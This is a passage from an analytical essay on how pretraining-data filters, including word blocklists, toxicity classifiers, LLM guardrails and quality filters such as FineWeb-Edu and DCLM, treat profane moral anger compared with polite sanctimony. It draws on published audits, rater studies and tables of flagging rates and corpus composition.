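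Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the systems' decisions follow the kind of words found on blocklists. That may be right, but C4's list consists largely of sexual vocabulary and guardrails also look for sexual content, so the list and the guardrails could agree on many sentences even if the guardrails weren't reacting to particular words.

The team then compared how often each system flagged mentions of different groups. The table gives the results for C4's list, Dolma's classifier and the guardrails.

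| Group mentioned | C4 word list | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
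| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |

These are shares of the sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't measure how likely a filter is to remove a mention of a transgender person from a corpus. They are more useful for comparing the filters. C4's word list flagged transgender people and women far more often than cisgender people and men, while Dolma's classifier made little difference between them. HateBERT flagged less than 1% of the sentences about any group. Much of the unequal treatment in filtering therefore comes from the word list.

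The filters also missed material they were meant to catch. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, MD-Judge marked 2,948 as harmful in its representation and toxicity category.

For the last part of the audit, two undergraduate linguistics students interning with the team read 500 of the sentences. For each one, they said whether they would remove it and what harm might come from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

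They most often kept a sentence because it gave practical information (76 sentences), expressed a political viewpoint (54) or represented a group (37). They kept 22 for the visibility of sex workers and 16 because they were first-person testimony. They most often removed a sentence because it treated sex workers as a commodity (41), and marked only 14 as hate speech or discrimination.

The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an estimate of how much of all filtered text is worth keeping. Only two students judged the sentences. They gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but their kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was just 0.46. No one coded the sentences for anger or moral content, so we can't tell from the audit how many of them expressed moral anger.

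One example comes close to plain moral anger, though it contains no swearwords. It accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum as a pretext to bring in foreigners as voters. The students would have kept it as a political viewpoint. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the four filters did.

### Who decides that swearing is toxic

Toxicity classifiers learn from labels that people assign, and those people disagree about swearing. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts and answer questions about their own beliefs. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five were racist towards Black people.

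Raters with more traditional values found the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), as did conservatives (0.17) and people who believe strongly in correct English (0.11). These correlations are modest. The raters also clearly distinguished swearing from racism, rating the racist posts as far more offensive than the posts with swearing.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, many of which combined swearing with racism or dialect. Traditional values were no longer significantly linked to dislike of ordinary swearwords, and the link with conservatism fell just short of significance. Conservative and traditionalist raters did find the posts in African American English somewhat more offensive. Black and white raters did not differ significantly.

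The swearing posts in the first study are all about everyday matters, such as mosquito bites that "fucking hurt", and none condemns anyone for a wrong. People who generally dislike swearing, whether conservative or progressive, might well forgive it in a furious post about a cause they support. The study therefore supports the claim that values affect how people judge swearing, but it can't show how they judge swearing in moral anger.

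In a pilot analysis, Sap and colleagues tested whether Perspective's scores reflect the views of people who dislike bad language. On posts in African American English, the scores followed language purists' ratings slightly more closely than other people's. But on posts with ordinary swearing, they matched no group's ratings of offensiveness significantly better than another's. Sap and colleagues also note that workers on Mechanical Turk, the crowdsourcing site where both studies found their raters, tend to be white and liberal. If Jigsaw's raters resembled these workers, they were probably a little more tolerant of swearing than the general public.

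Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.84 times as high among people who consider religion very important as among those who consider it unimportant, and 1.33 times as high among parents as among non-parents. Both groups were also more likely to give profanity as a reason. Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly.

More broadly, Kumar and colleagues found that people often disagree about what is toxic. All five raters gave the same rating for only 15% of the comments. Where Perspective gave a 90% likelihood that a comment was toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Of the comments that participants rated at least slightly toxic, only 37% were ones they said they would rather not see.

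This disagreement is lost when a developer merges several ratings into one label and then uses the score to decide whether to keep or delete a comment. If half of all readers think the tenant's language is excusable and half don't, no cutoff can match both opinions, because the filter must either keep her comment or remove it.

### Whose anger is lost

A blocklist removes angry writing by people who ordinarily use the listed words. If Dodge and colleagues' rates hold for angry writing, a complaint in African American English is almost seven times as likely to be removed as one in White-aligned English. A blocklist can also remove what people write about their own sexuality, because they may need a listed word to name the subject.

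The evidence on dialect is similar for classifiers, but weaker. *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman and colleagues, reports that Perspective's toxicity scores rose with the likelihood that a sentence was in African American English, with correlations of 0.16 for the first halves of sentences and 0.21 for the second. The paper warns that filtering with Perspective could reduce the amount of text by African American authors in a corpus.

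Not all of the anger that filters remove is justified, though. Someone who calls immigrants by a slur while denouncing them as criminals is also voicing profane moral anger, and few people would object to a filter that removed it. A filter that reacts mainly to the words will remove both this anger and the tenant's.

### How well the premise stands

The question here is what share of profane moral anger a filter removes. Defenders of filtering can correctly point out that much of the profanity filters remove is pornography or plain abuse, but that doesn't measure this share. A filter could remove every angry complaint on the web even if most of the text it removed were pornography.

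The low overall removal rates that Stranisci and Hardmeier measured, under 1% for every toxicity classifier and at most 0.13% for Perspective, can cause the same confusion. If one sentence in a thousand were profane moral anger, Perspective could have removed all of it. If one in a hundred were, Perspective must have kept at least 87% of it. We can't infer the removal rate for such sentences from the overall rate without knowing how common they are.

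A filter with a low enough cutoff also removes moral anger that contains little or no swearing. Kumar and colleagues give a comment typical of a Perspective score near 0.5. It begins "I'm so sick of this mess" and condemns both American political parties, and its crudest word is "suck". A filter with a cutoff of 0.7 or 0.8 would keep this comment, but one with a cutoff of 0.4 would remove it. Swearing therefore explains less of the moral anger that developers lose at low cutoffs.

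C4's word list removes every page that contains a listed word, compared with about 8% of pages in general, so it throws out angry moral speech that uses those words. A milder rule like the one used for ROOTS is less certain to remove such speech.

Classifiers probably do remove more angry moral speech when it swears, but nobody knows how much more. A classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments will very likely score the profane complaint higher than the plain one, but whether the filter then removes it depends on the cutoff. This pattern may well not hold for a filter like Celadon, which looks for bias rather than rude words.

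A small test could measure how swearing affects toxicity scores. Researchers could take a few hundred real complaints, remove the swearing from a copy of each, and run both versions through Dolma's classifier, Detoxify and, until it closes, Perspective.

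## Does polite, self-righteous moralizing pass the same filters?

Toxicity filters probably let most polite sanctimony through, but no published study appears to have run a toxicity classifier on sanctimonious texts and counted how many it flagged. Psychologists have studied moral grandstanding, but mainly why people do it. Young (2019), in *Psychological study of "moral grandstanding" helps explain why social media is so toxic*, reported on research linking grandstanding to how unpleasant online arguments become.

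C4's word list keeps sanctimonious text that contains no listed word, as the landlord example showed, but classifiers are harder to predict. The best evidence about them comes from research on condescension.

### Condescension as a substitute

Talking down to people is one visible sign of sanctimony, and researchers have labelled it on a large scale. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether newspaper comments were condescending, hostile or dismissive, among other things. They told the workers in the questionnaire that a condescending comment generally assumes an attitude of superiority and implies that the other commenter is ignorant, childlike, naive or unintelligent.

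This definition has no moral element, so it covers a programmer who sneers at a beginner's question but not a writer who praises her own compassion without belittling anyone. It also requires another commenter to talk down to, and a sanctimonious blog post may not be a reply to anybody.

Condescension can also be rude. *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues, 2021) reuses the same comments, and its example of condescension calls someone "just another pouting SJW" (social justice warrior, a term of abuse for progressives). A filter may therefore catch a smaller share of civil, sanctimonious comments than of condescending comments overall.

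The dataset contains 44,355 comments of up to 250 characters from the website of the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper. Three to five people judged each comment, without seeing the article or the rest of the discussion. One comment in every batch of seven was a test with a known answer, and Price and colleagues discarded the work of anyone whose accuracy on these tests fell below 78%.

The table shows how common each label was and how well people and a classifier could apply it. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The last two columns use AUC, the probability that a comment with the label gets a higher score than a comment without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Price and colleagues calculated AUC for one rater compared with the others, and for a classifier based on BERT, an early Google language model.

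| Label | Share of comments | Agreement (alpha) | One rater (AUC) | Classifier (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condescending | 5.5% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Antagonistic | 4.7% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Sarcastic | 4.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dismissive | 3.1% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Hostile | 2.5% | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Unfair generalization | 2.0% | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Unhealthy overall | 7.5% | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

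Condescension was the most common of the six specific faults and more than twice as common as hostility. Agreement among raters on it was low, though similar to what other researchers have found for sarcasm. Giving raters longer and more precise definitions didn't help. The classifier still did better than a single rater, so condescending comments have something in common that software can learn.

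Gilda and colleagues had less success with a different kind of neural network, which reached an AUC of 0.81 for hostility but only 0.67 for condescension. They also ran the comments through VADER, a program that rates the words in a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Hostile comments averaged −0.18, condescending ones −0.04 and healthy ones +0.04. By this measure, condescending comments are close to healthy ones, so a filter that depends heavily on crude or angry words has little to detect in them.

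Moralizing may contain even less for such a filter to detect. In the German corpus of moralizations described earlier, Becker and colleagues counted an average of 0.65 mentions per passage of people who would benefit from a demand, and 0.10 of people who would lose by it. They conclude that moralizing tends to emphasize good outcomes over blame.

### What Perspective makes of it

Price and colleagues also compared their labels with Perspective's toxicity scores. They report that the labels, especially those other than "antagonistic" and "hostile", measure something distinct from overt toxicity. This seems to support the premise, since a filter built on Perspective would then leave most condescension in place.

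However, they calculated these correlations only among comments that had at least one of the six labels. Suppose that healthy comments average 0.1 on Perspective, while condescending comments and other faulty comments both average 0.4. Within the faulty group, condescension would then have no correlation with toxicity, even though condescending comments score four times as high as healthy ones. A weak correlation in this group shows that Perspective doesn't distinguish condescension from other faults, but condescending comments could still score high, and the correlation can't tell us how many would survive a cutoff of 0.7.

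The comments are public, so anyone who still has access to Perspective could find out in an afternoon.

Other comparisons point more clearly towards the premise. Kumar and colleagues examined comments that Perspective and their participants rated very differently. Of those that Perspective scored high and people scored low, 82% involved profanity, such as a complaint about "damn cultural colloquialisms". Of those that Perspective scored low and people found toxic, 39% attacked an identity group and 17% were political. In one of these, the writer says "we need to actively fight against racism" by targeting only white people. Whether the writer was sincere or mocking, the comment is a moral demand in clean language.

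Conference notes on snurb.info describe a similar result from a project on tweets about immigration. Student coders labelled more than 18,000 American and 24,000 British tweets, and the researchers also ran the tweets through a toxicity classifier. The classifier scored profanity and insults highest, and did not give high scores to discrimination, hostility or character assassination. These notes are second-hand, so the finding deserves less weight than Kumar and colleagues' published figures.

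In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues took 219 snippets of about 200 words from television news programs on PBS, MSNBC and Fox News. Two people rated each snippet from 1 (most civil) to 10 (most uncivil). One MSNBC snippet mocks the White House by asking whether anything in this presidency is ever "really done and dusted". The raters gave it 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, but Perspective gave it 0.12 out of 1.

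Perspective's length limit may explain that gap. A 200-word snippet has roughly 1,100 characters, so if the limit of 501 characters already applied in 2021, the service left more than half of each snippet unscored. But that wouldn't explain why the uncivil Fox snippets, which were just as long, tended to score higher. Hede and colleagues attribute the difference to style, since incivility on Fox involved more name-calling, as in online comments, while on MSNBC it was more sarcastic and indirect.

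All of this evidence concerns snark, prejudice and political attacks, which are often nastier than sanctimony. If Perspective misses those when they contain no offensive words, it probably doesn't reliably catch writing that is polite and merely self-righteous.

### When a polite sermon gets caught

The subject of a moralizing comment can raise its score. Hede and colleagues found that words such as "Black", "gay", "Muslim" and "feminist" led Perspective to predict high incivility, although Jigsaw had already adjusted the service to reduce this. Jigsaw had tested the adjustment on simple sentences of the form "I am" plus an identity, and the problem reappeared in other sentences. Some words common in neutral news reports also raised scores. A polite moralizing comment about racism is therefore likely to score higher than an equally polite one about recycling.

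Polite moralizing may still pass. Only one snippet that people rated as civil or borderline scored above 0.5 on Perspective. For texts of this length, the topic's effect was usually too small to matter at the cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.8 that researchers often use, though a cutoff of 0.4 might remove more text.

Perspective was less accurate on single speaking turns, which are often shorter. A human reader marked an average of 0.29 turns per PBS program as uncivil, while Perspective scored more than one per program at 0.5 or above. Raters judged many of the segments it flagged on PBS and Fox to be civil. Short moral comments about race or religion are therefore more likely to be flagged than the snippet results suggest.

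But this kind of error affects sanctimony and plain moral argument alike. A filter that reacts to the word "Muslim" will raise the toxicity scores of both a self-satisfied essay on Islamophobia and a careful one, so it removes moral writing on certain subjects regardless of tone.

Filters trained on a language model's labels may have a different weakness, a tendency to flag harmless comments that address someone as "you". In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku labeled 12% toxic when they contained no "you" or similar word, and 51% when they contained four or more. When a single crowd worker was compared with the others in the same way, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic,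 but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Haiku labelled far more comments toxic than the crowd did, but this doesn't explain the pattern. On a smaller sample, Yue and Vance also made seven language models flag exactly as many comments as the crowd did. Every model still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none.

Preachers often say "you", so a filter trained on labels like these could well remove a sermon that tells readers to examine their consciences. This is the best recent evidence against the premise. The filter would also tend to remove plain arguments addressed to someone, such as "You should restore the heat today, because your tenants have paid for it." The sanctimonious landlord passage would pass, since it uses "some landlords" and "the rest of us" instead of "you". Yue and Vance didn't test any pretraining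 filters, and a filter with narrower definitions of harm, such as HarmFormer, might not make this mistake.

### Do people count condescension as toxic?

The usual definition of toxicity is broad enough to cover condescension, so classifiers would learn to flag condescending text if the people who label training data marked it as toxic.

Price and colleagues' raters apparently accepted most of the comments they found condescending. They checked each comment for six specific faults, including condescension, and also judged whether it had a place in a healthy online conversation. The "unhealthy" label correlated strongly with antagonism and hostility but very little with condescension.

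The few test comments for this question were very extreme, though, such as explicit abuse, and might have suggested to raters that only extreme comments counted as unhealthy. Price and colleagues also didn't ask explicitly about toxicity. Even so, their result makes it less likely that Jigsaw's raters rated many condescending but polite comments as toxic.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that the problem starts with how toxicity is defined. People disagree about what is rude or disrespectful, and even "I don't like you" divides raters. In some settings, mild-looking disrespect towards a teacher or an elder does more damage than swearing. Berezin and colleagues would call a remark toxic only if a particular audience sees it as breaking a norm and feels stress as a result. By that standard, a sermon could be toxic to the landlord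 even if it soothes his tenants.

Their proposal makes sense for moderating a forum, where the audience is known, but it is hard to apply to a pretraining corpus because the developer has no record of how anyone reacted to the text. Berezin and colleagues complain that detectors using only text behave like profanity filters.

### Moral vocabulary as a clue

If toxicity classifiers miss arrogance, moral vocabulary might help find it. Ehsani, Rezapour and Chatterjee (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications*, tried this on messages between software developers, where toxicity often takes the form of entitlement or arrogance. Researchers in the field count both as toxic.

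The first detector used just two inputs, a Perspective score and a politeness score. On comments from GitHub, a site where developers share code, three versions of this detector caught 42%, 46% and 58% of the toxic comments.

Ehsani and colleagues then added measures of sentiment and style, including swearing, which raised F1 by about two points. Finally, they added ten moral scores, for a virtue and a vice from each of five pairs, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. For each score, they averaged the positions of a list of moral words in a map of word meanings and measured how close a message was to that average, so a message can score high on "cheating" without using the word. The moral scores raised F1 by about two to seven more points, and the best results were 64.8% on GitHub comments and 67.5% on code reviews.

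The first of these results supports the premise, because Perspective and a politeness score together missed about half of the toxicity in a setting where much of it is arrogant. The gain from moral vocabulary is harder to interpret, because the GitHub data contained only 101 toxic comments and the improvement could come from insults as easily as from arrogance. A developer who calls someone's code disgusting, for example, is using language about degradation without being sanctimonious. In an earlier study, Ehsani and colleagues found that language about degradation and harm often accompanied toxic threads containing insults.

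Moral vocabulary would also be risky to use as a signal in a pretraining filter. The plain argument about the heating is full of ideas like harm, fairness and obligation, while the sanctimonious passage is mostly about the speaker's feelings, so a filter that flagged these ideas might remove the plain argument first.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) reports that ChatGPT had trouble with arrogance and passive-aggression, and only 49% of the comments it flagged were toxic according to the human labels. Language models also misclassify a comment in which a developer tells someone that a plugin already exists and "You have nobody to blame but yourself". Ehsani and colleagues suggest that the models may miss its condescension and irony. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these error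 rates are probably out of date, but the bias that Yue and Vance found in 2026 is a reason to test a new judge before trusting it.

### Would a condescension label fix the imbalance?

To treat the two registers more evenly, a developer could add a condescension classifier to the toxicity filter or partly replace the filter with one. Price and colleagues' questionnaire would be a promising start. They told raters to set aside their own agreement or disagreement with a comment, and said that a healthy conversation need not be friendly or free of vulgarity. Under those instructions, the tenant's swearing wouldn't count against her by itself, but raters could still mark a polite lecture as condescending.

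The TalkDown dataset (Wang and Potts, 2019) covers condescension in context, and the Don't Patronize Me dataset (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) covers patronizing language towards vulnerable communities. The second is closer to some kinds of sanctimony, such as writing that pities the poor in order to look kind. Gilda and colleagues, who cite both, call detecting such language an open problem, partly because condescension is often hidden under "flowery words".

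In practice, such a classifier would remove a lot of innocent text. If the scores of condescending and other comments form bell curves of equal width, the AUC of 0.78 from the table implies that a filter catching half of the condescending comments would also remove about 14% of all the others. Because only 5.5% of comments are condescending, roughly five out of every six comments it removed would not be condescending. A better classifier would remove fewer comments by mistake, but it would still be learning from labels on which people often disagree.

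Price and colleagues warn that their data isn't meant for training systems that moderate live discussions without human intervention. They suggest gentler uses, such as reminding commenters how their words may come across. Pretraining filters can't do this because they run long after the comments were posted.

Disagreement about tone can also lead raters to mislabel plain moral argument. In early trials, Price and colleagues' raters often mistook polite disagreement for dismissiveness, and the team added test comments to correct this. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) prints ten comments that human raters had labelled toxic and a language model had not. In one, the writer accepts that a verdict was legally correct, but argues that the legal system puts victims at an unfair disadvantage and that telling them to "suck it up" is wrong. The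 paper's note on this comment is "This does not seem toxic." The comment makes a reasoned moral argument, and a classifier trained on that label would learn to remove others like it.

Readers' own opinions probably affect what they see as condescending. Price and colleagues' raters marked a comment praising Iran and Turkey as "the BEST places to be a woman" as sarcastic, which makes sense only if they assumed the writer couldn't have meant it. Similarly, someone who agrees that the landlord should pay for a hotel may read the plain argument as a fair summary, while a landlord may feel that a stranger is lecturing him about his duties.

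A developer could limit the damage by marking condescending text instead of deleting it, as PaLM 2's developers did with some toxic text. The plain arguments would then stay in the corpus, but from each one the classifier wrongly marked as condescending, the model would learn that giving moral reasons is a way of talking down to people.

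## What do quality filters do to moral writing?

Quality filters discard far more text than toxicity filters do, though they aren't designed to detect rudeness. Some filtering pipelines keep only about 2% of raw web text, so even a slight bias toward one way of moralizing could change the corpus more than a blocklist does.

A quality filter can apply formal rules, compare a page with reference text, or predict how educational the page is. No published study appears to have tested any of these designs on the four kinds of moral writing, so the claims below about the landlord passages are inferences from how the filters work.

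### Formal rules

C4's filters kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar punctuation, and dropped very short lines and pages. Such rules remove menus, buttons and other text that isn't prose. DeepMind's rules for Gopher also set limits on repetition and symbols, and require a page to contain common English words such as "the", "of" and "with".

All four landlord passages consist of complete, punctuated sentences with plenty of common words, so these rules should treat them alike. Real anger is often less tidy. C4's rule would remove a tenant's complaint typed as one long line with no full stop, and a limit on repetition might remove one that says "shame on you" twenty times. People who write polite moral reflections probably punctuate them, so the rules would slightly favor civil sanctimony.

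Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, measured whose pages the filters remove. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page and used that page, where possible, to identify the owner's interests, occupation and location. They then ran six quality filters and four tools for detecting English on another page chosen at random from each site.

Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 42% from sites about furniture and jewelry, but only 19% from legal sites and from a group of personal blogs. Among occupations and other roles, jewelry designers lost 42% of their pages and illustrators 38%, while counsellors, psychotherapists and people who described themselves as atheists lost 16% or 17%. Removal rates varied less by place, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia.

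This is probably because shops fill their pages with product names and specifications, while counsellors and bloggers write paragraphs. Gopher's rules removed slightly more of organizations' pages (28.3%) than of individuals' pages (25.9%), although Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favor organizations, which can afford editors. Formal rules probably increase the share of moral writing in a corpus, whatever its register, because they remove so much text that isn't continuous prose.

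### Resemblance to reference text

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with a classifier trained to distinguish reference text from ordinary web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description. As examples of high quality, they used equal amounts of text from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, and for contrast they used random text from Common Crawl.

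The classifier learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighboring words. To score a page, it adds up the weights of the words and pairs on it and converts the total into a probability that the page is high quality. OpenAI used the scores to sample pages instead of setting a fixed cutoff, so a page with a low score still had some chance of being kept.

CCNet, a tool for extracting text from Common Crawl, compares pages with Wikipedia in a different way. A simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts each word on a page from the four words before it. The filter then calculates the page's perplexity, which measures how bad those predictions are:

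perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word. A perplexity of 300 means the model did about as badly as if it had chosen each word from 300 equally likely ones. A developer might keep only the third of the pages with the lowest perplexity.

Swearing counts against a page in this calculation, but doesn't automatically exclude it as a blocklist would. Suppose that each of the three profane words in the tenant's complaint is a hundred times less probable than an ordinary word (an invented figure). They would raise the perplexity of a fifty-word complaint by about a third, but that of a 500-word page by only 3%. The sanctimonious passage would also differ from an encyclopedia article, since phrases like "it saddens me" and discussions of anyone's "moral journey" are rare on Wikipedia.

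Gururangan and colleagues tested their copy of OpenAI's classifier on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, scored higher. Each effect was modest. For example, newspapers in areas with twice the home values, or with 17 percentage points more graduates among adults, had average scores about one percentage point higher. These and the other school characteristics together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

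The classifier's treatment of opinion writing is more relevant here. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, Gururangan and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

- Articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher.
- Doubling an article's length added 9 points.
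- Using "I", "we", "you" or a similar pronoun cost 5 points.

The pronoun penalty would apply to three of the landlord passages. The sanctimonious writer uses "I", "my" and "us", and both versions of the tenant's complaint use "we" and "our". Only the plain argument avoids the first and second person, so the penalty slightly favors it and doesn't favor sanctimony over anger. But subject affects the score much more than pronouns do, so a sanctimonious article about an election would probably score higher than a plain argument about a boiler.

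Scores for essays from an English-language exam also depended on the subject. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether young people give enough time to helping their communities averaged 0.16. Both questions invite moral judgement, but the first probably leads people to use words that are more common in journalism. The examiners' grades made little difference to the scores.

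Angry accusations can score highly too if they read like news. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news sources. One article that scored 0.93 falsely accused the German government of starving unvaccinated people to death, and the printed excerpt contains no swearing.

Lucy and colleagues ran the same classifier on the websites in their dataset. If a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, 38% of pages by news correspondents and 34% of those by essayists would remain, compared with about 10% for every group if the classifier had no preferences. When they instead removed the bottom tenth, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and the group of personal blogs lost 16%. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations also scored slightly higher.

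A filter based on reference text is therefore likely to favor moral writing by journalists and essayists over moral writing by ordinary bloggers. If the professionals are also more sanctimonious, the filter would favor sanctimony, but neither study measured that.

### Scores for educational value

A newer kind of filter is meant to estimate how much a reader could learn from a page. The best-known example was used to make FineWeb-Edu, a more selective version of FineWeb. As Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) explain in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, its developers had Llama 3 rate sample pages from 0 to 5, adding points for each successive criterion a page met. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, since running Llama 3 on the whole web would cost too much. Pages that score below 3 are typically removed.

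All four landlord passages would probably fall below that cutoff, because none of them teaches much. The plain argument might score highest, since it at least explains why a landlord has a duty to provide heat. A long essay on the history of tenants' rights could pass in any civil tone, and perhaps even with some swearing.

The ratings depend on what developers ask the rating model to look for. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a suite of French and English models, instructs Llama 3.1 to assess a page's grammar and language, and how useful it would be to someone seeking information. Under those instructions, the sanctimonious passage would gain for its correct prose but lose for its lack of information about the heating, whereas the angry complaints contain more facts.

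DCLM, another widely used open corpus, uses a fast classifier to compare pages with examples of helpful explanation. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, describe these examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4; the others include explanations from Reddit. DCLM's filter is therefore a hybrid, since it selects pages by resemblance, but to explanatory answers instead of an encyclopedia.

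It could therefore favor sanctimony in a way that FineWeb-Edu's filter doesn't. If GPT-4's answers in those conversations tend to be preachy, web pages with similar wording would score higher, and a manner GPT-4 acquired in post-training would affect the pretraining data of later models. This is speculation. The classifier looks only at words and pairs of words, and most of the wording it picks up may be typical of explanation rather than moralizing.

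### Polished moralizing, or less opinion of every kind?

Quality filters may favor edited, formal prose, which would increase civil sanctimony relative to anger. Alternatively, educational filters may reduce opinion writing of every kind, including both of these.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's main experiment helps separate the effect of polish from that of content. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

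The rewritten pages scored higher on all three classifiers. On FineWeb-Edu's, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages reached the cutoff of 3 after originally scoring 2 or less. The effect appeared in all 26 subject areas tested with FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

This supports the first account, since formal prose earns a higher score for the same information. But most pages that scored badly still did after a language model rewrote them as encyclopedia prose, so their content must have been the main problem. The tenant's complaint would probably be one of them, because a neutral summary of it would still be about one boiler. The rewriting may also have introduced errors or removed clutter, in addition to changing the style.

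Wettig and colleagues measured how two quality filters change the mix of text types in a corpus. They had a large language model label sample web pages with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, and trained small classifiers to label the rest of the 200-billion-token corpus. They then selected the highest-scoring 29 billion tokens with FineWeb-Edu's filter and, separately, with DCLM's. The table gives some relevant types' share of the corpus before and after filtering. The first five rows are formats and the last three are topics.

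| Type of page | Before | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Professional nonfiction, including editorials and essays | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia's | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Politics, including social issues | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
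| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Home and hobbies, including renting | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Each filter kept only about 15% of the text, and almost every type in the table lost most of its text, except knowledge articles, where FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 61%. The second account is right that the types where opinion writing is common all shrank. By these figures, FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 30% of professional nonfiction, 10% of personal blogs and 8% of comment sections. DCLM's filter kept about 24%, 16% and 22% of the same types.

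But what a model learns about tone presumably depends more on proportions than on totals, and the second account fits the proportions less well. FineWeb-Edu's filter roughly doubled the share of professional nonfiction, the category that includes editorials. Opinion writing as a whole may have shrunk, but it also shifted from amateurs to professionals. There were 0.8 tokens of professional nonfiction for every token of comments before filtering, and 3.1 after.

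DCLM's filter barely changed that ratio, raising it only to 0.9, because it also increased the share of comments. If profane moral anger is most common in comment sections, DCLM's filter might even raise that anger's share of the corpus, unless it systematically picks the calmer threads, which it may do. When Wettig and colleagues trained models on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as each filter's output, the models achieved 84% of the average benchmark gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. The gain from DCLM's filter apparently depends more on which pages it chooses within each category, and the table can't show which ones those are.

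A page's topic also matters. Pages about renting belong to a category that lost about half or more of its share under both filters, so all four landlord passages would be at a disadvantage on such a page. The same sentiments in an article about housing policy would count as politics, which gained share. Religious pages also gained, especially under FineWeb-Edu's filter, and they are a large source of moral writing in every register, from plain sermons to sanctimonious ones. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another filtered corpus, also reports that quality scores are distributed differently for pages about science, education, technology and health than for other pages.

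For FineWeb-Edu's filter, the first account seems closer to right about the balance between polished and rough opinion. It doesn't yet explain sanctimony, because polished opinion isn't always sanctimonious. An editorial can argue plainly, and much moral self-display appears on personal blogs, whose share fell. Professional nonfiction also includes obituaries, memoirs and profiles, so its growth may have little to do with moralizing. To find out, someone would have to label a sample of the surviving editorials, blogs and comments by moral register.

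There is also no sign that quality filters remove toxic text by accident. The two that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested kept most of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful.

### What if developers filtered less?

Developers might eventually do without quality filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter, which required common English words, kept 50% of the text, while the strictest, the full DCLM pipeline, kept 2%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often going through the same text many times.

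The smallest models did better on filtered text. But once a model had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough, it did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order, and models of this size eventually performed better with most amounts of this text than without it.

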